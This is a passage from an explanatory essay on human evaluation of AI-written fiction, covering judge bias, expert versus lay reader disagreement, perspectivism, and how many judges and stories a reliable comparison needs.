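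The passages had not changed, so these revisions have two possible explanations. The writers may have noticed a real weakness in their first reading, since smooth prose is easy to overrate in a short extract. Or they may have adjusted their standards to escape an unwelcome conclusion. The interviews can't establish which explanation is right, because no writer reconsidered a human passage that had won. The interviewer also asked directly whether the discovery had affected the writers' confidence, which may have encouraged them to say that it had. The interviews are good evidence that such revisions happen, but not of how often. If the editor rewrites her criteria after learning which model won, the new criteria can't serve as a neutral check on her earlier choices.

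### Why hiding the names helps only partly

A judge who doesn't see the author's name may still recognise the style. In the essay experiment by Cun and colleagues, 90% to 93% of readers identified the unlabelled AI essay. By contrast, the 905 people who guessed the authorship of stories for Sears and Weisberg did no better than chance. Those who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not. Spending weekends testing models therefore makes the editor better informed about them but also harder to blind.

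Readers who suspect that a text was written by AI can be biased against it even without a label. Cun and colleagues found that readers with a low opinion of AI's reasoning scored the AI essay lower, a result the researchers attribute to preconceptions. In the first experiment, however, readers gave their opinion of AI after scoring the essays, so a disappointing essay may have lowered that opinion.

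Prejudice is hard to separate from fair criticism in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's result, as it is in the TTCW scores. They suggest that fine-tuning won over the experts by removing the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language that had shown the text was AI-written. But these are also faults in the writing, so the experts could have objected to them without being prejudiced against AI.

Recognising clichés is part of competent reading. Editors already reject stock phrases from human writers, and knowing a model's habits helps an editor spot more of them. A metaphor that seems fresh in one story no longer does when she meets it in the sixth. This knowledge improves her judgement of faults that any attentive reader would mind, but it can distort her judgement when the habit is harmless. Suppose B often names its heroines Elara. The name does a story no harm, but the editor can tell from it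 that B wrote the story, and she may read the ending less generously as a result.

She could test herself by asking a colleague to slip in some human stories with the same habits. If she marks those down just as much, she is probably responding to the writing. She could also record a guess about the author after each verdict, and later check whether her preferences differed when she guessed wrong. Guessing before the verdict would encourage her to look for clues.

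### What a lone judge can do

The editor can take several precautions without finding a second judge, although some of them need a colleague's help for an hour or two.

| Precaution | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague picks the prompts, removes the names and shuffles the stories | Hides authorship and limits the influence of a stake | Recognition of a model's style |
| Each model comes first in half the pairs | Balances order within pairs | Contrast with the previous pair |
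| She writes down her criteria, and a rule for unclear cases, before reading | Stops her from changing standards to suit a favourite | Halo from one criterion to another |
| She reads a few pairs at a sitting | Reduces fatigue | Changes of mood between sittings |
| She judges a sample again some weeks later | Measures her inconsistency | Any bias that she repeats |
| She declares her interests | Lets readers discount her verdict | The bias itself |

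For the second judgement, the names should stay hidden and the order within each pair should be reversed. Even if she judges all ten pairs again, the result is only a rough guide, because a judge who makes the same choice 70% of the time in the long run will usually do so for between five and nine pairs out of ten. She may also remember her earlier verdicts, which would make her look more consistent than she is.

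The evaluator should declare facts such as payments, employment and friendships with developers. Given the results of the collage experiment, her assurance that she was fair should count for much less.

Severity, halo, stable preferences and recognition of a model's style can survive all six precautions.

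## Is disagreement between judges error or taste?

Suppose the editor prefers model A's story in one pair and her deputy prefers model B's. One of them may have misjudged the stories, perhaps by skimming an ending, or both may have read carefully and want different things from fiction. A coefficient such as kappa counts either case as a mismatch, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Researchers tend to take one of two positions on such mismatches. On the first, a text has a quality that judges perceive with error:

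score = quality of the text + the judge's error

If the errors of different judges are independent, they cancel out, and the average of a large panel approaches the quality itself. On the second position, which researchers often call perspectivism, good writing depends partly on the reader, so a score has another part:

score = quality that all readers recognise + how well the text suits this reader + the judge's error

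Averaging judges' scores cancels their errors, but it also hides how differently the text suited different readers. The result then depends on who the judges are, because the average includes their typical taste, which may differ between a hundred editors and a hundred subscribers.

### The case for error

Some disagreement between judges is plainly error, such as when one judge reads a story to the end and another stops concentrating halfway through. If researchers treated every disagreement as taste, no verdict could be wrong, and they would have no reason to prefer careful judges to careless ones.

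Better rating methods can also reduce disagreement. *RankME* (2018), a study of how people rate computer-generated text, observes that earlier researchers tended to blame inconsistent ratings on individual preferences. It introduced a method in which judges rate texts relative to each other on a continuous scale, and their ratings were significantly more consistent than with traditional methods. This suggests that preferences didn't cause all of the earlier inconsistency, though they may explain what remained.

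Supporters of this position can also point out that average ratings repeat when items are rated again, as they did for Wong and Paritosh's word pairs. But both sets of those ratings came from the same kind of rater, so any taste the raters shared would have repeated too.

### The case for perspectivism

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, give the best-known argument that low agreement need not mean bad data. They examined 135 papers from specialist language generation conferences between 2008 and 2018 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. Only 24 papers reported agreement between judges, and most of the figures were below 0.67. Klaus Krippendorff, whose scale for interpreting agreement is widely used, advises researchers to discard data below that level. Applying his rule strictly would have eliminated most of these evaluations.

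Amidei and colleagues reply that this standard suits tasks with a right answer, such as labelling the parts of speech in a sentence. On questions such as whether a text is fluent or useful, two people can hold "different, although equally valid, opinions". Judges differ in background knowledge, education and ideas about language, and so do the text's intended readers. Researchers who removed these differences from an evaluation would not be measuring how real readers respond.

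They also show that low agreement can hide a consistent pattern. In one of their data sets, three experts scored 5,822 descriptions of images from 1 to 4. Their kappa was only 0.52, below Krippendorff's standard. But when the experts differed, the second was systematically more generous than the first, and the third more generous than the second. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures how often two judges put a pair of texts in the same order, was 0.98. Ignoring ties, the experts ordered about 99% of pairs the same way.

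Gamma somewhat overstates the judges' agreement, because a four-point scale produces many ties and gamma leaves them out. The example also concerns differences in strictness, which are easier to deal with than differences in preference. If the editor consistently prefers A's stories and her deputy consistently prefers B's, the correlation between their scores will be low or negative, even though neither is careless. Amidei and colleagues recommend further checks, including asking judges to assess the same texts again.

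Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) warned that unchecked efforts to reduce disagreement between judges could lead developers to reward less natural language. A researcher evaluating fiction who kept only the criteria on which everyone agreed might measure spelling and coherence but learn little about humour or surprise.

Both positions can be partly right, because some disagreement can be error and some taste, even between the same two judges. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* traces disagreement to the judge, the material and the context, and argues that many questions have more than one correct answer.

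### Separating the two

A second reading by the same judge can help separate error from taste, because noise changes between readings while a settled preference should stay the same. In the study by Kramer and colleagues, ratings of faces correlated at 0.62 when the same student rated them twice and at 0.37 between different students. Under the three-part model above, about 37% of the variation in a student's ratings came from something all the students saw, another 25% (0.62 − 0.37) was personal but repeatable, and the remaining 38% was noise. Treating everything the students didn't share as error would have misclassified about two-fifths of it.

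The split between error and taste may be very different for fiction, but fiction benchmarks lack the repeat ratings needed to calculate it. Hirota and colleagues fitted LLM judges to business experts' past scores, and judges fitted to one expert matched that expert better than judges fitted to several. This is indirect evidence that experts have stable standards of their own.

Even if judges rated each piece twice, the consistent differences between them would reflect more than taste, because a bias such as a dislike of present-tense narration would affect both ratings.

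### Six experts and a novelist

A panel of ten similar people will show differences in taste between individuals, but not between kinds of reader. The panel can agree well and still give a result that other kinds of reader would reject. Most studies of AI writing use only one kind of reader, so they can't show whether others would reject their results.

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) matched the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron against GPT-4 Turbo, which was then among the best models. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films. For each of the 60 titles, Pron wrote a synopsis of about 600 words in Spanish, and GPT-4 wrote one in Spanish and one in English. Six critics and literary scholars, in two groups of three, scored the texts from 0 to 3 without being told who had written them.

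Pron's average for creativity was 1.94, roughly double GPT-4's. For originality of style, he averaged 1.70, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4's English texts and 0.36 for its Spanish ones. The experts got better at recognising GPT-4's texts as they read more of them, so prejudice may have widened the gap, but the gap is too large to be explained by noise.

The individual scores were less consistent. Experts gave GPT-4's synopses the highest score for creativity eleven times, each time for a different synopsis. Three experts read each synopsis, so the other two, who were similarly qualified, always scored it lower. If the expert who gave the highest score had been the only judge, readers would have seen only that score.

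Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only experts, and that the public might see a different gap between Pron and GPT-4.

### One preference model for each reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI writing and others find the opposite. They took the perspectivist position as their hypothesis and combined five existing data sets, with 1,471 texts and 101 judges in total.

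| Texts | Written by people | Written by AI | Judges | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | 61 | 61, by a small model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Stories from HANNA | 96 | 960, by ten older systems | 10 online workers | Not given |
| Comic stories about a fight with a pterodactyl | 5 | 60, by 12 models | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| Synopses from *Pron vs Prompt* | 60 | 120, by GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
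| Stories from the TTCW study | 12 | 36, by three models | 7 experts | 2.2% |

Software measured 17 features of each text. Some describe the sentences, such as their average length, grammatical depth and readability. Others describe the variety of themes, the number of rhetorical devices, or how much the mood changes. The proxy for originality was how poorly a language model predicted the words.

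The underlying idea is that each reader values a text according to a weighted sum:

value of text x to reader j = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the text's features, and w₁ to w₁₇ are the weights this reader gives them. A reader who cares about changes of mood but not sentence length would give mood changes a large weight and sentence length a weight near zero.

To estimate something like these weights, Marco and colleagues turned each reader's scores into choices between pairs of texts. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict these choices from how the two texts differed on the 17 features. The forests predicted choices better than logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. Each forest also shows how much each feature contributes to its predictions, which gives a profile of 17 numbers for each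 reader.

Sorting the profiles into two groups by similarity largely separated the readers by expertise, although the sorting used no information about who they were. Most of the business students and online workers fell into one group, and most of the literary experts into the other. The creative writing students were divided between the two.

Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered more in the lay group's profiles, while variety of themes, sentence rhythm and the handling of mood mattered more in the experts'. How predictable the words were was similarly important in both groups. The texts experts preferred also tended to be less cheerful. Pron's synopses had an average sentiment score of 0.05, close to neutral, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4's.

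### Different readers or different texts?

The range from 57.6% to 2.2% does not by itself show that AI writing pleases lay readers and not experts, because the writers, models and tasks also changed between data sets. The business students compared a small model's synopses with short, lightly edited ones from sources such as Wikipedia. The experts in the TTCW study compared AI stories with fiction from The New Yorker. Business students might also have preferred the New Yorker stories, and literary experts might have rated the Wikipedia synopses poorly.

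No text had both lay and expert judges, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the texts they read rather than from their expertise. A random forest can learn only from features that vary among those texts. The New Yorker stories, for example, are less cheerful than the models' stories and use less predictable language. If an expert preferred them for their plots, the forest could still give mood a high importance, because mood also helps to distinguish those stories.

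Marco and colleagues also caution that the associations they found don't establish causes, and that none of their features captures qualities such as allusions to other books. Their method is useful because it describes individual readers instead of averaging them. To show that experts and lay readers want different things, researchers need both groups to judge the same texts.

### The same passages, two kinds of reader

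*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) met this requirement. People with MFA training and models from 2024 imitated well-known authors, apparently in the same experiment that was behind Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews with writers. The 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online compared the same pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgements, half on the quality of the writing and half on how well a passage captured the author's style.

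The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage 60% of the time, its odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the odds for the human passage are 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.67, or about 2.25. A ratio of 1 means readers have no preference, a higher ratio means they prefer the AI passage, and a lower one means they prefer the human passage.

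An odds ratio makes a preference look larger than it is, so the percentages below give p, the share of choices that went to AI. The ratio here is (p / (1 − p))², so its square root gives the odds, p / (1 − p), and p follows from those.

| AI method | Question | Readers | Odds ratio | AI passage chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
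| Prompted | Style | MFA-trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | MFA-trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

When judging quality, MFA-trained readers chose the human passage nearly three times as often as the prompted AI passage, while general readers chose the AI passage more often. After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI passage, general readers by a wider margin.

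Random error can't explain the general readers' preference for prompted AI text. Careless readers would pick each passage about half the time, which would move the result towards 50% but not past it. The general readers' true rate of choosing the AI text was probably between 55% and 59%, judging by the study's 95% confidence interval. Either they valued something that the MFA-trained readers didn't, or they shared a bias.

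The kappas show, however, that the general readers agreed little among themselves. On the quality of prompted text, two MFA-trained readers would have agreed on about 77% of pairs, against 61% by chance, and two general readers on about 55%, against 51% by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement because general readers have diverse tastes, but the general readers may also have read less carefully. The MFA-trained readers received $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while the general readers received about $15 an hour. The researchers required written reasons and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but these checks can't ensure that both groups paid equal attention.

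The general readers' slight preference for prompted AI text therefore poorly predicts what any one of them preferred, and one general reader's choice would have been almost useless for predicting another's. An MFA-trained reader's choice was a better guide to what similar readers thought, but it would have led to the wrong prediction about the general public.

Part of the gap between the groups came from the MFA-trained readers' aversion to AI prose. They were much less likely to choose a prompted passage if detection software rated it as probably AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion. The MFA-trained readers may have been better at noticing stale language. They may also have favoured the style their programmes teach, since the human passages also came from MFA-trained writers.

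The general readers' preference for AI writing may not be limited to this sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared unlabeled human and AI passages, and 54% preferred AI.

### When the average erases the result

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* compared stories by 60 people and 60 models and found an even sharper reversal. Each story was meant to be about five sentences long and include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The two student experts scored all 431 stories for creativity on a five-point scale, and 96 lay readers rated 273 of them.

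| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Both groups, weighted equally | 3.02 | 2.99 |

The experts rated human stories 1.25 points higher, and the lay readers rated AI stories about 1.2 points higher. The last row is a simple average of the two above it, and it is rough because the lay readers didn't rate every story. The average suggests that people and models were equally creative, which neither group believed. This is a clear example of why perspectivists object to averaging.

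The researchers also found that experts gave higher scores to stories that differed in meaning from the others written with the same three words. Lay readers gave those stories lower scores and preferred stories with more distinct words. The AI stories were wordier and more alike, so these patterns may partly reflect that lay readers liked the AI stories more than experts did.

The experts might have disliked the AI stories because they had read so many of them. The models repeated themselves heavily, using the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. The experts read every story and had many chances to notice the repetition. The lay readers rated an average of about 14 each, so a plot that an expert was reading for the tenth time could still seem new to them. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent difference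 in taste comes from how many stories each group read, and lay readers might move towards the experts' view after reading more.

### A different taste or an untrained eye?

Researchers who find the same division between experts and lay readers can interpret it differently. The study of 60 people and 60 models suggests that complexity gives an illusion of creativity "to the untrained eye", which makes the lay verdict a mistake. Marco and colleagues, however, consider rich sentences and readable prose legitimate priorities.

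Statistics can't settle whether disagreement between judges is error or taste. The poets and students in the study by Kaufman and colleagues were judging different things, but this doesn't show that the students were wrong. Showing that would require a standard of good poetry independent of both groups. Using the poets' opinion as the standard would assume that they were right.

A partial test for telling error from taste is whether readers would accept a correction. Suppose a reader praises a story's opening image as original, then learns that the same model has used it in thirty other stories. If she withdraws the praise, her first verdict was a mistake by her own standards, but if she says she enjoyed the story and doesn't care about the others, she is reporting a taste.

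The subscriber's answer may also depend on how she understood the question. Originality depends partly on how a text compares with others, so wide reading gives an expert relevant knowledge. Enjoyment doesn't depend on that comparison, and an expert who tells the subscriber that she didn't really enjoy the story has misunderstood what she reported. Experts therefore have a stronger claim to correct lay readers about some qualities than about others.

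Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno build on 2022 work by Bizzoni and colleagues, who take a middle course they call mild perspectivism. They combine judgements within a class of readers with a similar social or professional background, but keep the classes separate. Errors within a class still cancel, and the method avoids results like the 3.02 and 2.99 above. It depends on choosing the classes well, though, and the low kappas among general readers suggest that "readers with a college degree" is too broad.

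### What a middling average can hide

Taste can also divide readers within a single group. Suppose five readers score one story 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and another 1, 2, 6, 6 and 7. Both stories average 4.4, but everyone found the first fairly good, while three readers loved the second and two disliked it. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first story and 2.4 for the second.

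Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, looked for this pattern in ratings by 115 people, each of whom read one of 12 stories by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Stories with higher average creativity scores tended to have less spread in their scores (the correlation between average and standard deviation was −0.71). Readers tended to agree about stories that averaged above 5.5 and disagreed much more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. Sathya and colleagues conclude that a score of about 4.5 often means readers were divided, rather than that they agreed the story was mediocre, and they recommend publishing the spread of scores along with the average.

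The recommendation is sound, but the evidence for polarisation is limited. Part of the correlation follows from the scale. A story can average 6.5 out of 7 only if nearly everyone gives it a 6 or a 7, whereas an average of 4.5 leaves room for much more disagreement. Scores scattered evenly from 2 to 7 would also produce a large spread, so a large spread doesn't prove that readers split into two groups. With only 8 to 11 readers per story, the two patterns are hard to tell apart. Since each person read a single story, a low score could come from a strict reader as easily as from one who disliked the story.

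The same study has some evidence that a reader's verdict can change. Participants rated a story's creativity straight after reading it, answered eleven questions about features such as its plot and emotional effect, and then rated its creativity again. Ratings of stories written in a cold, technical tone rose by 0.30 points on average, and ratings of melancholic ones fell by 0.21. These changes are small and come from small groups, but they suggest that two readers with the same tastes could disagree because one answered at once and the other thought about the story first.

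Judges can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Readers' empathy with the characters was the best predictor of their enjoyment, but it had almost no influence on whether they called a story creative. If the editor asks which story is more creative and her deputy asks which she would rather read, they can choose different stories even if they have the same taste and neither makes an error.

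### Whose opinion one judge reports

Even a careful, consistent and well-qualified judge can mislead people who read differently from her. If the editor resembles the MFA-trained readers, her opinion of a prompted model's passages would be a fair guide to what other trained writers think, but not to the preferences of the general readers in the same experiment, who tended to prefer the opposite. For the fine-tuned passages, she would probably have picked the same winner as the general readers, but she would have underestimated its lead.

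Her score of seven to three does not show which situation she is in, because it reflects only her own preferences. A split between editors and subscribers becomes visible only when both read the same stories. She also cannot assume that she represents even her own profession, since one literary expert often gave GPT-4 a top score when two others did not.

A magazine editor who is the only judge can make her verdict more useful by naming the readers she has in mind. If she says only that "model A's stories are better," anyone might rely on it. She is well placed to say "I would publish more of model A's stories in this magazine," and the developer of a bedtime-story app would know to treat that verdict with caution. To make a claim about her subscribers, she would have to show some of them the stories.

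## How many judges and texts does a comparison need?

The magazine editor compared two models on ten prompts. Suppose a developer asks her to compare five models on 100 prompts, with stories averaging 1,400 words, as in the TTCW study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The models would produce 500 stories, or 700,000 words. At 250 words a minute, she would spend about 47 hours reading before she scored anything. The developer could ask for fewer stories or divide them among several judges, and these choices affect the result differently.

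### What the reading costs

Scoring can take much longer than reading. Four stories of 1,400 words take about 22 minutes to read, but the experts who applied the TTCW needed 2 to 2.5 hours for each set of four, because they also answered 56 questions and explained their answers. At that pace, one expert would need 250 to 313 hours for 500 stories. The experts were paid $80 a set, so at that rate 500 stories would cost $10,000 with one expert per story, or $30,000 with three.

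Simpler tasks are cheaper. *SRS-Stories* (2025) paid online readers £6 to rate eleven stories written for language learners, a task estimated to take 45 minutes. One story was a trap, with its paragraphs out of order and grammatical errors added, and the researchers rejected readers who rated it too highly.

The table shows what it would cost to have one judge evaluate each of 500 texts at published rates of pay. The texts differ in length, so the last column is only a rough guide.

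| Study | Judges | Task | Pay | Cost for 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues (TTCW) | Experts | Four stories, with 14 tests and reasons for each | $80 | $10,000 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues (imitations of authors) | MFA-trained readers | Ten pairs of short passages | $75 | $1,875 |
| *RAVEL* | People with training in writing | Nine texts | $10 | $556 |
| *SRS-Stories* | Online readers | Eleven stories | £6 | £273 |

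Judges' pay is only part of the cost. *StoryAlign* (2026), which hired English students to score stories, spent about $10,000 in total, including the cost of building and running its own rating platform. It also reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of stories.

Testing a new version of a model takes 100 new stories, or more than nine more hours of reading. The editor should also reread some older stories, because her standards may have shifted since she scored them. An 80,000-word novel takes over five hours to read, so in 47 hours she could finish only eight, fewer than two from each of the five models.

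### Dividing up the variation

An intraclass correlation separates variation between texts from all other variation. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides that other variation into its sources. Researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They then use these estimates in a decision study to predict how reliable the results would be with other numbers of judges and texts.

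When several judges score stories by two models, their scores vary for four main reasons apart from any real difference between the models:

- Some of a model's stories are better than others. This is the text variance.
- Some judges are stricter than others. Strictness cancels out of the comparison if every judge reads equally many stories by each model.
- Some judges like one model's style more than other judges do. This is the model-by-judge variance, an example of an interaction, in which the effect of one thing depends on another.
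- A judge may respond unusually to a particular story, or be tired or careless. This is the residual variance.

Suppose J judges compare two models, with T separate texts per model and R readings per model. (If three judges all read the same ten stories by a model, T is 10 and R is 30.) A model's average score then contains three kinds of luck. Luck in which texts the model happened to produce averages out over T texts, luck in which judges took part averages out over J judges, and residual error averages out over R readings. Each model's average has its own share of this luck, so the variance doubles when one average is subtracted from the other:

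variance of the difference = 2 × (text variance / T + model-by-judge variance / J + residual variance / R)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. The formula assumes that the judges divide the work equally. If both models answer the same prompts, the actual error will be somewhat smaller, because an awkward prompt tends to lower both models' scores.

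### Sixty readings, spent three ways

As an invented example, suppose that the text variance is 0.5, the model-by-judge variance is 0.2 and the residual variance is 0.5, all in squared points on the rating scale. The magazine can get at most 60 readings per model. If the editor does them all herself, reading 60 different stories per model, the variance of the difference is 2 × (0.5/60 + 0.2/1 + 0.5/60) = 0.433, and the standard error is 0.66 points.

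The table compares this with two ways of sharing the work among six judges. The values in the last column hold if one model is truly better by half a point and errors follow a normal distribution.

| Design | Texts per model | Standard error | Chance that the worse model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge reads 60 texts per model | 60 | 0.66 | 22% |
| Six judges all read the same 10 | 10 | 0.43 | 12% |
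| Six judges each read a different 10 | 60 | 0.32 | 6% |

In the editor's case, 0.400 of the total variance of 0.433 comes from her personal preference for one model's style. Reading more stories doesn't reduce this part, so even if she read a million stories by each model, the standard error would still be 0.63. She would know her own preference very precisely but little more about which model similar editors would prefer.

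When the editor reads ten stories per model, the standard error is 0.77. If she reads another fifty per model, which adds 100 readings, it falls only to 0.66. If her deputy reads the original ten per model instead, which adds only 20 readings, it falls to 0.59.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) found a similar pattern in automated scoring. Using several models and prompts improved reliability most, and repeating the same set-up improved it least.

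This lesson depends on the model-by-judge variance. If it were zero, the editor alone would be as precise as six judges reading separate stories, with a standard error of 0.18 in both cases, and more precise than six judges who all read the same ten stories. With the other two variances unchanged, she is less precise than the six judges who share ten stories only if the model-by-judge variance is above 0.05.

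Giving each judge different stories produces the most precise comparison, but then nobody can check how far the judges agree about the same story. To make that check possible, the magazine can have each judge read eight stories per model that nobody else sees and two that all six judges read. This raises the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.34.

### How many raters and prompts do ideas need?

*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) estimated variances from real ratings of short creative ideas. The ideas were answers that 80 people had given to four prompts. Two prompts asked for unusual uses of a brick and a knife, and the other two asked what would happen if people no longer needed sleep or were only 12 inches tall. Three lay raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 2,091 answers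 from 1 to 5. They had instructions but no training, and each was paid $16, less than a cent per answer.

The people who wrote the answers correspond to the models in the editor's comparison. The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from each source, for one rater and one prompt.

| Source of variation | Uses | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | 24.4% | 11.0% |
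| Differences between prompts | 10.2% | 0% |
| Strictness of raters | 26.6% | 56.9% |
| Person by prompt | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| Person by rater | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Rater by prompt | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Everything else | 14.1% | 14.2% |

The raters differed greatly in strictness, but this didn't affect how people ranked because all three raters scored everyone. The larger problem was that a person who did well on one prompt often did less well on another. With three raters and two prompts, the reliability of a person's average was 0.65 for the uses task and 0.52 for the consequences task. Hass and colleagues regard 0.80 as excellent, but by their formula, even an unlimited number of raters would reach only about 0.71 and 0.60 with two prompts.

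Adding prompts improved reliability more than adding raters did. Hass and colleagues conclude that, with three raters, four prompts about uses are enough to reach a reliability of 0.80, while at least eight prompts about consequences are needed. Their published variances give slightly lower figures, 0.79 for four uses prompts and 0.77 for eight consequences prompts, so five and ten would be safer.

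The uses prompts are also good evidence for using a lone rater. By the same formula, one lay rater would reach 0.80 with seven such prompts, because raters hardly differed in whose ideas they liked. Person-by-rater variance, the equivalent of model-by-judge variance, was only 1.2% of the total and 5% as large as the variance between people. For the consequences prompts, it was 23% as large as the variance between people, so one rater would need about 100 prompts to reach the same 0.80. Both estimates are rough because they come from three raters.

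Stories probably leave more room for such preferences than one-line uses for a brick do. When MFA-trained and general readers compared human passages with those of prompted models, the two groups preferred opposite sides, which is a large interaction between judges and sources. That result compares two kinds of reader, so similar editors may differ less. Measuring how much they differ requires several of them to read several stories by each model.

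In a second experiment in the same study, three other raters gave one overall score to each person's list of answers to a prompt. This was far less work, but reliability with two prompts was only 0.33 for both kinds of task. It stayed below 0.80 in every design that Hass and colleagues plotted, with up to ten raters or ten prompts. An editor who gives a model a single mark for a batch of stories is taking a similar shortcut.

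Reliable ratings could still measure the wrong thing. On the prompt about sleep, the new raters' average scores correlated at −0.10 with an earlier study's scores for the same answers. Adding more raters of the same kind would have made the new averages more precise, but the two studies would still have disagreed.

Scores for longer pieces of writing can be reliable with few raters if the writers differ enough. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.81 for two writing tasks and two human raters. The coefficient also rose with the number of tasks.

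### More texts or more judges per text?

In the invented example, it is better to have many stories read once each than a few stories read several times. Researchers who study human evaluation in AI disagree about which is better, largely because they want to measure different things.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this question with professional translators. Thirteen translators marked errors in translations by up to 15 systems per language pair, producing nearly 140,000 ratings. Three translators rated each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies from the data and check whether they agreed. They counted two studies as agreeing only if every significant difference between systems in the first went in the same direction in the second.

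With the number of ratings fixed, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, so Riley and colleagues recommend one rater per item. Their studies still divided the documents among several raters, so the recommendation doesn't support using a single evaluator for a whole study. A study can have one judge per text and still average over many people's tastes.

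It also mattered which texts each rater received. Rankings were most stable when one rater scored all the systems' translations of the same document. In the English–German data, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without such a rule. Stability was usually in between when each rater scored equally many translations from every system, but of different documents. Where raters had not received balanced sets, adjusting each rater's scores to the same average and spread recovered some of the lost stability.

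Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable results for English–German, but giving most of it to a few raters gave more stable results for English–Chinese. Pairs of English–Chinese raters agreed poorly on how to rank the systems on a single document, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 (1 would be identical rankings), but the average rose to 0.85 over all the documents they shared. They disagreed mostly about particular documents and not about the systems, and this is when having one person read many documents is most useful.

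Riley and colleagues acknowledge that stable results aren't necessarily accurate, and they warn that their advice may not suit tasks unlike translation. Judging a story's ending leaves more room for taste than finding translation errors does.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons of two systems, using ratings of whether comments were toxic, whether chatbot conversations were safe, and what tweets revealed about people's jobs. One system reproduced the human answers and the other was a slightly corrupted copy. For totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, the researchers varied how many items were rated and how many raters judged each one. In every data set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the two systems apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

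The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on the measure. If a system only had to match the majority's answer, adding items usually helped more than adding raters. For the toxic comments, the smallest design that was sufficient on this measure used 2,500 ratings, one per comment. If the system had to match the full spread of people's answers, 1,000 ratings were enough, with 120 raters per comment. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 dishes, which would reveal more about particular dishes.

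The editor needs the first approach to find out which model writes better on average, because extra stories make the averages more precise. If she wants to know whether a story divides readers, she needs many readings of that story.

None of these simulations used fiction, so they don't show that ten is the right number for stories. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that even when a language model scores most items, there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many need human review.

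The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also treated each rating as if it came from a new person, but a judge who is harsh on one text is often harsh on the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking who gave each rating. One of their data sets has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, ignoring the raters' identities gave a p-value of 0.019, and tracking them gave 0.045. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good, so the higher value means the evidence was weaker than it had seemed.

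Groups of people had rated the toxic comments in batches of 20. Correcting for the dependence between ratings raised the number needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The same correction applies to a lone reader of fiction. The editor's 60 readings of each model are not independent opinions, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will make her result look much more certain than it is.

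### Sixty-five stories and ten raters

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, distributed stories among judges in a way that others can easily copy. They asked 12 language models and five student writers to write about an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Each model wrote five stories and each student wrote one, for a total of 65. The models' stories averaged 379 words.

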